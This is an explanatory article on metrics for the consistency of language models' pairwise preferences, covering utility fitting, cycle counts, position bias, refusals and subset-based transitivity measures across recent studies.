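# Consistency metrics beyond transitivity for the preferences of language models

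## What a preference test records, and what transitivity leaves out

In a preference test, a language model answers a long series of questions by picking one of two outcomes each time. Models will also state their values fluently when asked, but one such statement is little evidence of what they prefer. Thousands of separate choices are better evidence because researchers can measure how consistent they are with each other. The best-known measure is transitivity, which requires that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Large models nearly always meet this requirement, at least on the sets of outcomes that researchers have tried, so most doubts about the stability of their preferences now concern other kinds of consistency.

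### From answers to scores

Most tests use a forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of two options with no way to abstain. A simple one looks like this:

> Here are two things that could happen. Which would you rather see happen?
> Option A: You receive a kayak.
> Option B: You receive $10.
> Reply with one letter, A or B.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote a template in *Utility Engineering* that several later groups have borrowed. The question is "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and the two options are short sentences about anything from a kayak to a fall in global poverty to an asteroid strike.

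Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question with A on one run and B on the next. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask the model about each pair 20 times. They use each order ten times because some models favour one letter regardless of which option it labels. The share of runs in which the model picks x rather than y is the choice probability, p(x over y).

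Suppose a model picks the kayak over the $10 in 18 runs of 20, a horse over the kayak in 13, and the horse over the $10 in 19. The three choice probabilities are 0.90, 0.65 and 0.95. A preference graph shows each outcome as a point and draws an arrow from the outcome that won the majority of runs to the one that lost. The graph doesn't show the size of the majority, so 13 wins and 19 wins produce the same arrow.

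A utility model keeps the sizes. It gives each outcome a score and predicts the choice probabilities from the scores. The usual one goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. Each outcome o has a utility that varies from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and the outcome with the higher utility on the day wins. If the two utilities vary independently, then

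P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. It turns a gap of zero into a probability of 0.5 and a large gap into a probability near 1. Fitting the model means searching for the values of μ and σ that bring the predictions closest to the observed choices.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which recently reused the method, sets every σ to 1. If we do the same and give the $10 a score of 0, the choice probability of 0.90 puts the kayak at 1.81, and the 0.65 puts the horse at 2.36. The formula then predicts that the horse beats the $10 with probability 0.95, which matches the model's choices. If the horse had won only 12 of those 20 runs, all three arrows would point the same way as before, but no set of scores would reproduce the three probabilities. A close fit is therefore a stricter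 requirement than an absence of cycles.

The other common choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one: P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−[s(x) − s(y)]), where s(x) is the score of x. From the same probabilities of 0.90 and 0.65, it predicts 0.94 for the third pair.

### Why a ranking needs completeness and transitivity

Scores put all the outcomes in a single order, which some sets of preferences don't allow. Preferences that are both complete and transitive always allow it. Completeness means that for any two outcomes x and y, the respondent prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent between them. Transitivity, in its full form, means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

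For a finite set, the proof gives each outcome a score equal to the number of outcomes in the set, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as every outcome counted in y's score, so x's score is no lower. If x is strictly better than y, x's score also counts x itself, which y's score does not, so x's score is higher. Completeness ensures that every pair has a preference for the scores to match. Conversely, as lecture notes from Simon Fraser University point out, any preferences that scores can represent must be complete and transitive.

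Scores of this kind show only the order of the options. For example, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 give the same ranking. Only choice probabilities give a reason to interpret the size of the differences between scores.

When strict preferences in a forced choice violate transitivity, the graph contains a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, C over A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the classic objection to such cycles. A stamp collector with those preferences owns stamp A. A dealer offers her C for A plus ten cents, then B for C plus ten cents, then A for B plus ten cents. She accepts every time, and ends with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying for each swap however much she has already lost, which critics dispute. A simpler objection, which doesn't involve money, is that someone with a cycle over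 A, B and C has no guidance about which of the three to take.

Completeness gets less attention, and forced choice nearly imposes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, and who may be unable to compare the two losses. A model given this pair must still answer A or B, and its answers go into the graph. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, measuring it as the average share of runs that went to the majority option. A respondent that flips a coin 20 times for every pair would score 58.8% on this measure, because 20 flips usually don't split evenly. In the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues simulated such a respondent and got 58.7%, while GPT-4o scored 90.3% and so was far from guessing.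 They acknowledge, though, that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements".

### The result of 2025

*Utility Engineering* (February 2025), written mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is the starting point for nearly all later work on this subject. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. These outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test 20 times each, so an algorithm picked 8,965 of them (about 7%), favouring pairs whose scores looked close and outcomes with few comparisons so far.

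Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models were more decisive and produced fewer cycles. In randomly chosen triads (sets of three outcomes), the cycle rate fell below 1% for the largest models. Thurstone scores also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. On pairs held out from fitting, the scores for GPT-4o predicted the majority choice 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the simulated coin-flipper. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense" and grow more coherent with scale.

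A cycle rate should be compared with the rate that random choices would produce. A triad of outcomes contains three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible results. Two of the eight are cycles, so random choices produce a cycle in one triad out of four. A rate below 1% is at least 25 times lower than that. This calculation assumes that every pair has a winner. With an even number of runs, some pairs can tie, and if a tie cannot be part of a cycle, the chance rate drops to about 11% for ten runs per pair. A rate below 1% is still far lower than chance.

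The claim about scale is weaker, because these comparisons measure scale by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge. That score has a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy of the fitted utilities. Models that do well on MMLU also read the options more accurately and follow the instruction to answer with a letter more reliably, so some of the gain in coherence could come from better comprehension.

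The models are also old. They all came out in 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced the most capable ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B) several times. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) reports a later test of GPT-5.1, run in December 2025. The model chose between every pair of 144 classroom scenarios, written in German, ten times per pair. Of 10,000 sampled triads, 22 (0.22%) were cycles, and the fitted scores agreed with the majority choice on 92.79% of the pairs.

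The low cycle rate seems to hold in a newer generation of models, but the scenarios made consistency easy. Autenrieth wrote three for each of 48 teaching principles, one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that breaks it. About two thirds of all pairs therefore compare scenarios of different kinds, and a model could prefer a tutor that encourages questions to one that sorts children by cultural background without much of a system of values. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer in all ten runs on 74% of the pairs. Cycles tend to come from close comparisons, and this set had few. The 500 outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues, which include both asteroids and kayaks, probably produce many lopsided pairs too, although their algorithm favored close pairs when selecting which to test.

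### Three respondents without a single cycle

Even a perfect score on hard pairs would leave many questions unanswered. For example, three invented respondents compare four outcomes, which form six pairs and four triads: "Clinic receives $100", "Malaria is eradicated", "Museum opens" and "War ends". None of the respondents ever produces a cycle, and each gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated.

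The first respondent always chooses the outcome that comes first alphabetically. It chooses the $100 for the clinic over the end of malaria, the end of malaria over the museum, and the museum over peace. The ranking is complete and transitive, and scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 reproduce all six choices. Examining the respondent's internal activity might not reveal the alphabetical rule either. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, on the internal activity of models and found that in larger models the probes could recover the fitted utilities. This is evidence of an internal ordering, but a probe might recover alphabetical order just as well. Rewording an outcome does reveal the rule, because the first outcome falls from first place to third when it is written as "One hundred dollars goes to a clinic".

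The second respondent reacts to what the outcomes mean, and its ranking looks sensible: malaria, war, museum, clinic. When the researcher replaces "Which would you prefer?" with "Which would you choose?", the ranking becomes museum, clinic, malaria, war. Each ranking is perfectly transitive, but the choice reverses on four of the six pairs. Pooling the answers hides the reversals, because those four pairs now average 0.5 and look like indifference, while the other two keep their direction and the graph still has no cycle. Researchers disagree about whether real models behave like this. Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted scores stayed highly correlated when they reworded the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) fits a separate Thurstone model for each setting in which a language model might work, and reports that the setting shifts the language model's preferences between countries.

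The third respondent ranks the outcomes malaria, war, museum, clinic under every wording. The researcher raises the clinic's $100 to $10,000, then to $100 million. The clinic stays last and loses to the museum as often as before. This is logically consistent, since someone might care that little about clinics. But if the same thing happens with every outcome that comes in amounts, the respondent is probably reacting only to the topic of each sentence, and its scores don't measure how much of one thing it would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues describe at least one case in which GPT-4o did better, picking a car over $1,000 but $10,000 over the car.

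Counting cycles in triads does not show whether a language model repeats its answers, whether longer cycles occur where triads show none, or whether the ranking survives a paraphrase or a new framing. It also does not show whether choices change as an option gets gradually better or worse, which *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests with graded versions of the same outcome. Separate tests are needed to check whether the probabilities that the language model states, or that a utility model predicts, match how often the language model makes each choice. Another open question is whether the model acts on its ranking when doing so means giving something up. The subtitle of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) refers to a gap between utility and behaviour.

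## Collecting the choices

Before researchers can count cycles or fit scores, they have to decide how often to ask each question, at what temperature, and in which order to list the options. They also need a rule for answers that pick neither option. These decisions can greatly change the results, but papers often leave them to an appendix. For example, a model that always answers A can look perfectly consistent, indifferent or random, depending on the design.

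### Repeats, temperature and the noise floor

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and then draws a word at random, with higher scores making a word more likely. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how much chance enters the draw. If A and B are the only possible answers and u is the logit, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[u(A) − u(B)] / τ))

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is a standard economic model of choice, with temperature setting the size of the random part. A logit gap of 1.39 gives a choice probability of 0.80 at temperature 1, 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and 0.67 at temperature 2, so decisiveness scores from studies that used different temperatures are not comparable. Rankings are less sensitive to temperature. Mazeika and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments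 at temperature 1, found that the average scores of outcomes correlated above 0.99 across temperatures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o, the number of repeats mattered more than the temperature.

Suppose a model picks x over y with probability 0.8, and a researcher asks the same question twice. Both answers are x with probability 0.64 and both are y with probability 0.04, so the two answers disagree 32% of the time. In general, if the model picks x with probability p, the disagreement rate is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is 0.5. This disagreement under exact repetition is the noise floor. If a researcher rewords the question and 35% of the answers change, the rewording accounts for only about three percentage points of that.

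The noise floor depends on the number of runs behind each verdict and on how close the pair is. If each verdict is the majority of ten runs rather than a single answer, the floor for this pair falls from 32% to about 1%. For a closer pair, with p at 0.6, it falls only from 48% to 21%. The comparison is therefore fair only if the researcher measures the floor on the same pairs, and with the same number of runs, as the test.

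The number of repeats also limits how precisely p can be estimated. The standard error of a choice probability from n independent runs is √[p(1 − p)/n], which is 0.11 for 20 runs at p = 0.5, and halving it takes four times as many runs. In the earlier example, the horse beat the kayak in 13 of 20 runs. A respondent flipping a coin would produce a majority at least that large, for either option, 26% of the time, so that arrow in the preference graph could easily be noise.

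Both formulas assume that the runs are independent. This fails at temperature 0, where the model always outputs the word with the highest logit, so ten repeats are ten copies of one observation. The repeats also can't distinguish a choice the model would make 51% of the time at temperature 1 from one it would make 99% of the time. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to choose between films at temperature 0, ten times per pair. Agreement with the majority answer ranged from 0.959 to 1.000, and three models never varied in 400 calls. The few changes were mostly on pairs of films with close scores, and probably came from small numerical differences in how the servers process each request.

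Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models whose answers to a fixed question never varied, but its rankings did vary. Jee and Shaw also ranked the 200 films in five separate runs, each with its own sample of pairs and a random order of options in each question. Haiku's rankings had an average correlation of 0.831 between runs, the lowest of the eight models.

Repeatability is more informative at higher temperatures. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question at temperature 0.7, each with written reasoning, and measured the share that agreed with the majority. Models that scored higher also tended to be more transitive on all three tasks. Ten coin flips have an average majority of 62%, so a score in the low sixties is no better than chance, even though the lowest possible score is 50%.

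*Incoherent Values?* asks some models for only a letter and lets others reason first, reading the choice from a final line. When a model reasons first, each word is sampled, so two runs can reach different answers. The logits for the final letter then give the choice probability only for one run's reasoning, so estimating the overall probability requires sampling full answers repeatedly.

### Position bias and swap consistency

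Many models favour the option in one position, regardless of its content. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which a model chose between a text written by a language model and a competing text. Models chose the text shown first between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. In the median run, the model chose the same position in both orders for 40% of the items. The bias can also vary between runs of the same model. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

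Newer models still have position bias. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, some as recent as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by letting them choose which of two questions to answer. Six of the 20 had a bias strong enough that they would pick the question in one position at least 76% of the time when both were equally attractive.

Liu and colleagues measure swap consistency, which they call commutativity, as the share of pairs on which the same item wins in both orders:

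s = (number of pairs with the same winner in both orders) / (number of pairs)

The models tested are now old. Llama 2 7B scored 57.5% and Gemma 2 9B scored 78.1% on judging which of two summaries was more coherent. They scored 56.0% and 86.5%, respectively, on putting events in order, a task with more objective answers.

Noise also lowers swap consistency. A model with no position bias that picks x with probability 0.8 in either order will pick the same option both times only 68% of the time if asked once in each order. Swap consistency shows position bias only to the extent that it falls below the agreement between repeats in the same order.

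Pooling both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues do, is one way to correct for the bias. Jee and Shaw instead randomise the order in each query. This balances the bias over a large set, but a pair that comes up only once or twice may appear mostly in one order. Wang and colleagues also randomise, then estimate the bias by adding a constant α to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(first option wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[s(first) − s(second) + α]))

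Buchanan and Foster use the log-odds, the logarithm of P(A)/P(B). They subtract the log-odds of the swapped version from those of the original and halve the result. This removes a constant bias, which adds the same amount to both versions, and keeps the preference, which changes sign with the swap.

The first option usually carries the letter A, so a habit of choosing the first option looks the same as a habit of choosing the letter A. Separating the two habits takes four versions of each question, so that each outcome appears in each position under each letter. Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with random labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that position matters more than the letter, at least for their models.

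Asking a model to reason before it chooses doesn't reliably reduce position bias. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason before choosing between investment portfolios, the bias grew in three of them. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 on the log-odds scale. In Qwen 3 8B it changed direction, from 0.31 in favour of the first option to 1.14 in favour of the second.

### What averaging hides

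Pooling answers from both orders prevents position bias from being mistaken for a preference, but it also discards information. The table shows four invented respondents choosing between x and y. The last two columns compare single answers.

| Respondent | Picks x when x is first | Picks x when x is second | Pooled p(x over y) | Same answer when asked again | Same winner after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
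| Always picks A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Mild preference, no bias | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 58% | 58% |
| Stronger preference, biased | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 70.5% | 45.5% |

The respondent that always picks A and the one that flips a coin have the same pooled probability, although only the first is predictable. With ten runs in each order, always picking A produces an exact tie on every pair, so the preference graph has no arrows and therefore no cycles. The coin-flipper ties on only 18% of pairs, and the graph gets an arrow in a random direction for each of the rest.

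If the researcher instead asks about each pair once, with the two options in random order, a model that always picks A also produces random arrows. This is one reason strong position bias can go with more cycles, an association that Wang and colleagues found. Always picking A can therefore raise the cycle rate in one design and not affect it in another.

Pooling also hides a difference between the two respondents at 0.70. Their preferences look equally strong, but if the bias is a constant on the log-odds scale, the correction used by Buchanan and Foster puts the biased respondent's preference at 0.80. The pooled figure is closer to one half because the bias pushed the probability close to 1 in one order, where it had little room to rise. Publishing the results for each order separately requires no extra data and lets readers apply either correction.

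### Does "always A" mean "no preference"?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as a sign of indifference. They argue that models have learned to pick a fixed letter when they are indifferent between two options and the question doesn't let them say so. In their example, GPT-4o prefers a car to $1,000 and $10,000 to the car, whichever option is listed first. When the choice is between the car and $3,000, it answers A in both orders. On this reading, GPT-4o values the car at roughly $3,000.

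They also compare utility models fitted with and without averaging over both orders. If a model answers "A" in both orders, averaging counts this as a 50–50 split between the two options. Across a wide range of language models, the averaged version predicted held-out choices markedly better. They call this strong evidence that order effects are a learned way to signal neutrality. The favored letter varies between models. On a sample of close pairs, GPT-4o tended toward A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly toward B.

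A meaningless bias toward the first option would produce the same answers. Suppose the bias adds 3 to the log-odds of picking that option, and that GPT-4o's preference for the money over the car, on the same scale, is −6 at $1,000, 0 at $3,000 and +6 at $10,000. At $3,000 only the bias matters, so the model picks the first option 95% of the time in either order. At $10,000 it picks the money almost always when the money comes first and 95% of the time when it comes second, because the preference of 6 outweighs the bias of 3. At $1,000 it picks the car at the same rates.

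The better fit doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. If a bias decides close pairs, the winner in any single order depends partly on the options' positions, and scores for the outcomes can't predict that effect. Averaging over the orders removes it whether or not the bias reflects anything about the model's preferences. The improvement does support the weaker claim that a model with order effects can still have a meaningful underlying ranking.

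Buchanan and Foster look most closely at when position determines a model's choice. They showed seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This happened in none of 1,260 comparisons when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, in 14% when the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. A position bias that decides near-ties would produce this pattern, but so would a model that signals indifference by picking the same position.

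If the bias were constant, it would also predict how often a model picks the first of two identical options, which Buchanan and Foster tested. They estimate the bias in Qwen 3 14B on ordinary pairs at 1.38, enough to pick the first of two identical portfolios about 80% of the time, but one label received more than 99.9% of the probability. For Ministral 3 8B, the bias on ordinary pairs predicts 59%, and they observed 96%. So position affects these two models' choices much more when the options are identical. This is consistent with a convention for "no difference", although a bias that strengthens as other reasons weaken would produce the same results. Gemma 2 9B doesn't follow the pattern, with 67% predicted and 60% observed.

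Other results from the same study count against the idea that the bias is a learned code for "no preference". The bias in Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option on one set of portfolio pairs and the second option on pairs drawn at random, but a learned code should not switch letters when the portfolios change. In Llama 3.1 70B the bias was nearly the same size on easy and hard pairs, which looks like a constant additive effect. All of these models are open-weight and most are small, so the results don't settle what GPT-4o was doing, but they do make it risky to assume one explanation for every model.

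Slightly improving one option would help distinguish the explanations. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, then $3,100 should beat the car in both orders, because any extra money breaks a tie. If it keeps answering A in both orders from $2,000 to $6,000, exact indifference cannot be the reason. Either a bias is overriding real preferences across that range, or the model cannot compare the two options closely enough for the extra money to matter. The published example uses only $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, so the width of the range where the model answers A in both orders is unknown.

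A more direct test offers "equal" as an answer. If "always A" means indifference, the model should choose "equal" on exactly the pairs where it used to answer A in both orders. Partial overlap is weak evidence, because near-ties can produce both position bias and "equal" answers. A mismatch would be more useful. For example, suppose a model answers "equal" between $2,800 and $3,200 but not between $2,000 and $6,000, yet picks A in both orders on the second pair when forced to choose. That model has preferences that its position bias hides.

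### Refusals and third answers

Models don't always pick one of the options in a forced choice. In the portfolio test, Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to words other than A and B. Suppose a model refuses to answer in 12 of 20 runs and picks x in 7 of the other 8. Dropping the refusals gives a choice probability of 0.88, while counting each refusal as half a vote for each option gives 0.65. Both figures are valid, but the first covers only the runs with an answer and the second treats refusals as indifference. Refusals probably cluster on sensitive questions, so a study that drops them without reporting their rate may describe the model's values only on topics where it tends to answer.

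When models answer in their own words, researchers need a rule for what counts as a choice. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts free answers into A, B, "balanced" and "unclear", and counts refusals as "unclear". The coding is based on an answer's final position, so an answer that praises both options and then leans toward one counts as a choice.

It helps to record "equal" and "it depends" as separate answers. Someone who finds two options equally good should prefer either one once it is slightly improved, while someone who cannot compare them may stay undecided. Under forced choice, neither case can be told apart from a weak preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allows both answers, leaves them out of the ranking and reports their rate separately. The excluded pairs tend to be the close ones, where cycles are most likely, so preferences can look more transitive than they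 would with those pairs included.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different kinds of sources, with too little detail to settle the conflict. When "Can't be answered" was available as a third answer, most models still chose a side in most cases. The order in which they trusted the sources stayed fully transitive, and for 11 of the 13 it was the same order as under forced choice. At least on that task, forced choice hadn't created the ranking.

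The absence of "equal" answers is weak evidence of a preference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models about preferences that the given information left open. The models chose by predictable rules, such as alphabetical order, instead of abstaining. An explicit option to express uncertainty stopped this in only some settings.

Other models choose such an option too often. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to exam questions that all had a correct answer. One fine-tuned version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model chose that option on 86.5% of the questions in a science test, and its accuracy fell by 49 points. The baseline version chose it on 7.1%. If a model like this answered "equal" to the car and $3,000, we would learn little about how it values either.

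Abstention can also depend on the material. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) gave models contradictory instructions in different formats, let them answer "uncertain", and found no uniform tendency to abstain within a model. A model's overall abstention rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it will abstain on a particular pair. The test of the indifference claim needs its own controls, drawn from the same kind of outcomes. These are pairs of identical options, where "equal" is the right answer, and pairs where one option is plainly better, such as $10,000 against $1,000, where "equal" is wrong.

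## Finding cycles of any length

Most studies check only triads for cycles. This is enough when every pair of outcomes has a strict winner, because any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three.

If a model prefers one outcome in every pair, any cycle in its preferences implies a cycle of three. Suppose the model prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to A, and consider its preference between A and C. If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If it prefers A to C, then A, C, D and E form a cycle of four. Repeating this step on the shorter cycle either finds a cycle of three or removes another outcome, so it must eventually produce a cycle of three. The argument works for a cycle of any length. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) gives this result as the reason cyclic triads (cycles of three) are the basic units of inconsistency.

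Longer cycles therefore add information only when some chords are missing. A chord is missing when the researcher never asked about the pair, the pair tied, or the researcher dropped it because the majority was too small.

### A square without diagonals

Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, and nobody asked it to compare A with C or B with D. Every triad is missing one comparison, so a researcher who counts cyclic triads finds none. But no ranking fits the four answers, because A would have to be both above and below D. Asking about either missing pair would produce a cyclic triad. For example, if the model prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if it prefers A to C, then A, C and D do.

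A confidence threshold can produce the same square from complete data. Suppose one option wins 16 of 20 runs on each of the four sides and 11 of 20 on each of the two diagonals. A researcher who keeps only pairs with at least 15 wins will drop the diagonals, which is reasonable because an 11 to 9 result could easily be noise. But this removes every complete triad and leaves the cycle of four in place.

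The number of inconsistent triads depends on how ties are treated. If both diagonals tie, the square has no cycle of three strict preferences. But full transitivity also requires a model that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, so a tie between A and C is a violation, and all four triads in the square fail. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the triad count to ties, which raises the largest possible number of inconsistent triads among four items from two to four. In a forced choice, an even split can also come from position bias, so counting ties as violations partly measures position bias.

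Missing pairs are normal in large studies. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 7% of the pairs among their 500 outcomes. If they had picked those pairs at random, the data would contain about 7,700 complete triads and about 177,000 squares without diagonals. Their algorithm didn't pick at random, so the real numbers differ, but counting only triads in data this sparse would miss most of the places where a short cycle could occur.

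To check for cycles of any length, we can repeatedly delete any outcome that no remaining outcome beats. If this removes every outcome, the order of deletion is a ranking that fits all the arrows. If we reach a point where every remaining outcome is beaten by another, the remaining outcomes contain a cycle. The test takes very little computing time even with thousands of arrows, but it shows only whether a cycle exists, and with hundreds of outcomes one odd answer is enough to create one. The measures below are meant to quantify how far the data are from a ranking.

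### The share of cyclic triads

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a measure for judges who compare every pair of n items. If w is the number of pairs that an item wins, the number of cyclic triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

where the sum runs over all the items. The first term counts all triads. A triad without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two, so the sum counts the triads without a cycle. The coefficient of consistence, written ζ, compares T with the largest value it can take:

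ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even

Suppose the researcher fills in the diagonals of the earlier square and finds that the model prefers A to C and B to D. Suppose also that a fifth outcome, E, beats the other four. E then has 4 wins, A and B have 2 each, and C and D have 1 each. So T is 10 − (6 + 1 + 1) = 2, T_max is 5, and ζ is 0.6.

A ζ of 0.6 for five outcomes is barely above guessing. A respondent flipping coins makes a quarter of triads cyclic on average, which gives an average ζ of 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n, where n is the number of outcomes. This is 0.5 for five outcomes and 0.09 for 30. In large sets, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triads that are cyclic, so a cycle rate below 1% corresponds to a ζ above 0.96.

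*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates ζ when pairs are missing by calculating r from only the triads whose three pairs were all asked. The estimate is unbiased if the choice of pairs is independent of the answers. Algorithms that favour close pairs violate this condition. Close pairs produce more cycles, so the estimate will probably be too low.

They used the coefficient to judge three small open-weight models that ranked people by need in four datasets, three of households seeking housing in St. Louis and one of emergency patients. Llama 3 8B had the highest ζ on all four. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest ζ on three, but its rankings agreed most between runs on all four. Neither measure can replace the other, because a respondent could invent a new ranking for every run without ever producing a cycle, or give the same cyclic answers every time.

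Pokharel and colleagues also report that r stayed about the same as the number of items grew. In a Bradley-Terry model with a fixed gap between neighbouring scores, r falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of items, because most triads then contain only easy comparisons. They conclude that the language models' errors don't depend on the distance between two items in the way Bradley-Terry predicts. However, they made the smaller sets by deleting items at random, which leaves the expected share of cyclic triads unchanged whatever process produced the answers. The constant r is therefore not evidence against Bradley-Terry.

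Triad counts can also miss inconsistency that is spread thinly over many comparisons. In simulations, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found that a test based on Kendall and Babington Smith's triads had limited power to detect when no set of scores fit the data. A test that combined information from all the comparisons did so much more often.

### Subsets of more than three items

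Liu and colleagues draw random subsets of K items and report the share that contain no cycle:

s(K) = (number of sampled subsets without a cycle) / (number of sampled subsets)

The K items form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(K(K − 1)/2) possible sets of answers, and K! of these are rankings. A model that answers by coin flip therefore scores 0.75 on average for K = 3, 0.375 for K = 4 and 0.117 for K = 5. The paper gives the number of possible sets of answers as 2^K, which is a mistake, because five items would then have only 32 sets of answers but 120 rankings.

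In the five-outcome example, the same ten answers give an s(3) of 0.8, an s(4) of 0.4 and an s(5) of 0. When every pair has a winner, a larger subset fails only if it contains a cyclic triad, so raising K can lower the score but can't reveal a new kind of failure. The lower scores can help to separate models that all score near 1 on triads, but a score means little unless K is reported with it.

When some pairs are missing, larger subsets can reveal cycles that smaller ones miss. A square whose four sides form a cycle, with no preferences recorded for its diagonals, scores 1 for K = 3 and 0 for K = 4. The chance level also changes, since random choices would make only 2 of the 16 possible squares cyclic, giving a score of 0.875. Subsets with very few pairs nearly always pass, which makes sparse data look consistent.

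The study tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on the summary and event tasks described earlier, and on judging which of two documents was more relevant to a query. With K = 5 and direct answers, scores ranged from 68.1% (Llama 2 7B on documents) to 97.2% (Phi-3 mini on events), all far above 11.7%.

Reasoning before answering made the models less transitive. In Liu and colleagues' results, 29 of the 30 scores fell and the other stayed the same, though they describe this as a decline in some cases. Mistral 7B's score on summaries dropped from 95.1% to 64.7%. They suggest that a model that reasons may apply a different standard to each pair. Sampling noise in the reasoning could also contribute.

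Alongside transitivity and swap consistency, they measure negation invariance, the share of comparisons in which the model reverses its choice when asked the opposite question, such as which summary is worse. The three scores can differ a lot. When comparing summaries, Mistral 7B scored 95.1% for transitivity, but its 59.9% for swap consistency and 51.2% for negation invariance were not far above the level of random guessing.

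The order of the options may explain part of that gap. The algorithm printed in the paper presents each pair once, always showing the item earlier in the list first. A model that always picked the first option would reproduce the order of the list and score 100% on transitivity. This bias would affect the score differently under other ordering rules, so a transitivity score is hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

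Cycles cause practical problems when a sorting algorithm infers some comparisons from earlier ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by using merge sort to rank summaries. Phi-3 mini was more transitive than GPT-3.5, and its rankings correlated slightly better with human rankings (0.339 against 0.335), even though it agreed with people slightly less often on single pairs. The gap in correlation grew to 0.017 after averaging over both orders. This is weak evidence that transitivity helps, especially because Mistral 7B was more transitive than either model but had the lowest correlation of the five models compared, at 0.277.

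The paper's method, REPAIR, is meant to remove contradictions from a model's training data. It scores each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons, and ranks the items by that score. It then discards the original comparisons and trains the model on new ones that follow the ranking. An extended version adds the opposite questions.

To test REPAIR, the researchers took human comparisons of summaries and flipped 10% of the labels at random. They then trained Llama 3 8B on different versions of the data:

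| Training data | Transitivity, K = 5 | Swap consistency | Negation invariance | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Noisy comparisons | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| REPAIR | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| REPAIR with opposite questions | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% | 69.7% |

Training on the task, even with contradictory labels, produced most of the gain in transitivity. REPAIR added 3.5 points, and agreement with people didn't improve. Negation invariance rose only when the training included opposite questions. A model can thus learn to pass a particular consistency test without making better judgements, so training on such a test makes its score less informative.

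### Tiers, and the fewest arrows to reverse

Two outcomes belong to the same strongly connected component if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. Any outcome that shares a component with another lies on a cycle. If we merge each component into a single point, no cycles remain. *BlitzRank* (2026) uses this to produce a ranking in tiers, with the members of a component tied. In the five-outcome example, E is alone at the top and A, B, C and D share the tier below. The components also give a measure of inconsistency, the share of outcomes in components of three or more, which is 80% in this example. It works even when some pairs are missing, and it covers cycles of every length.

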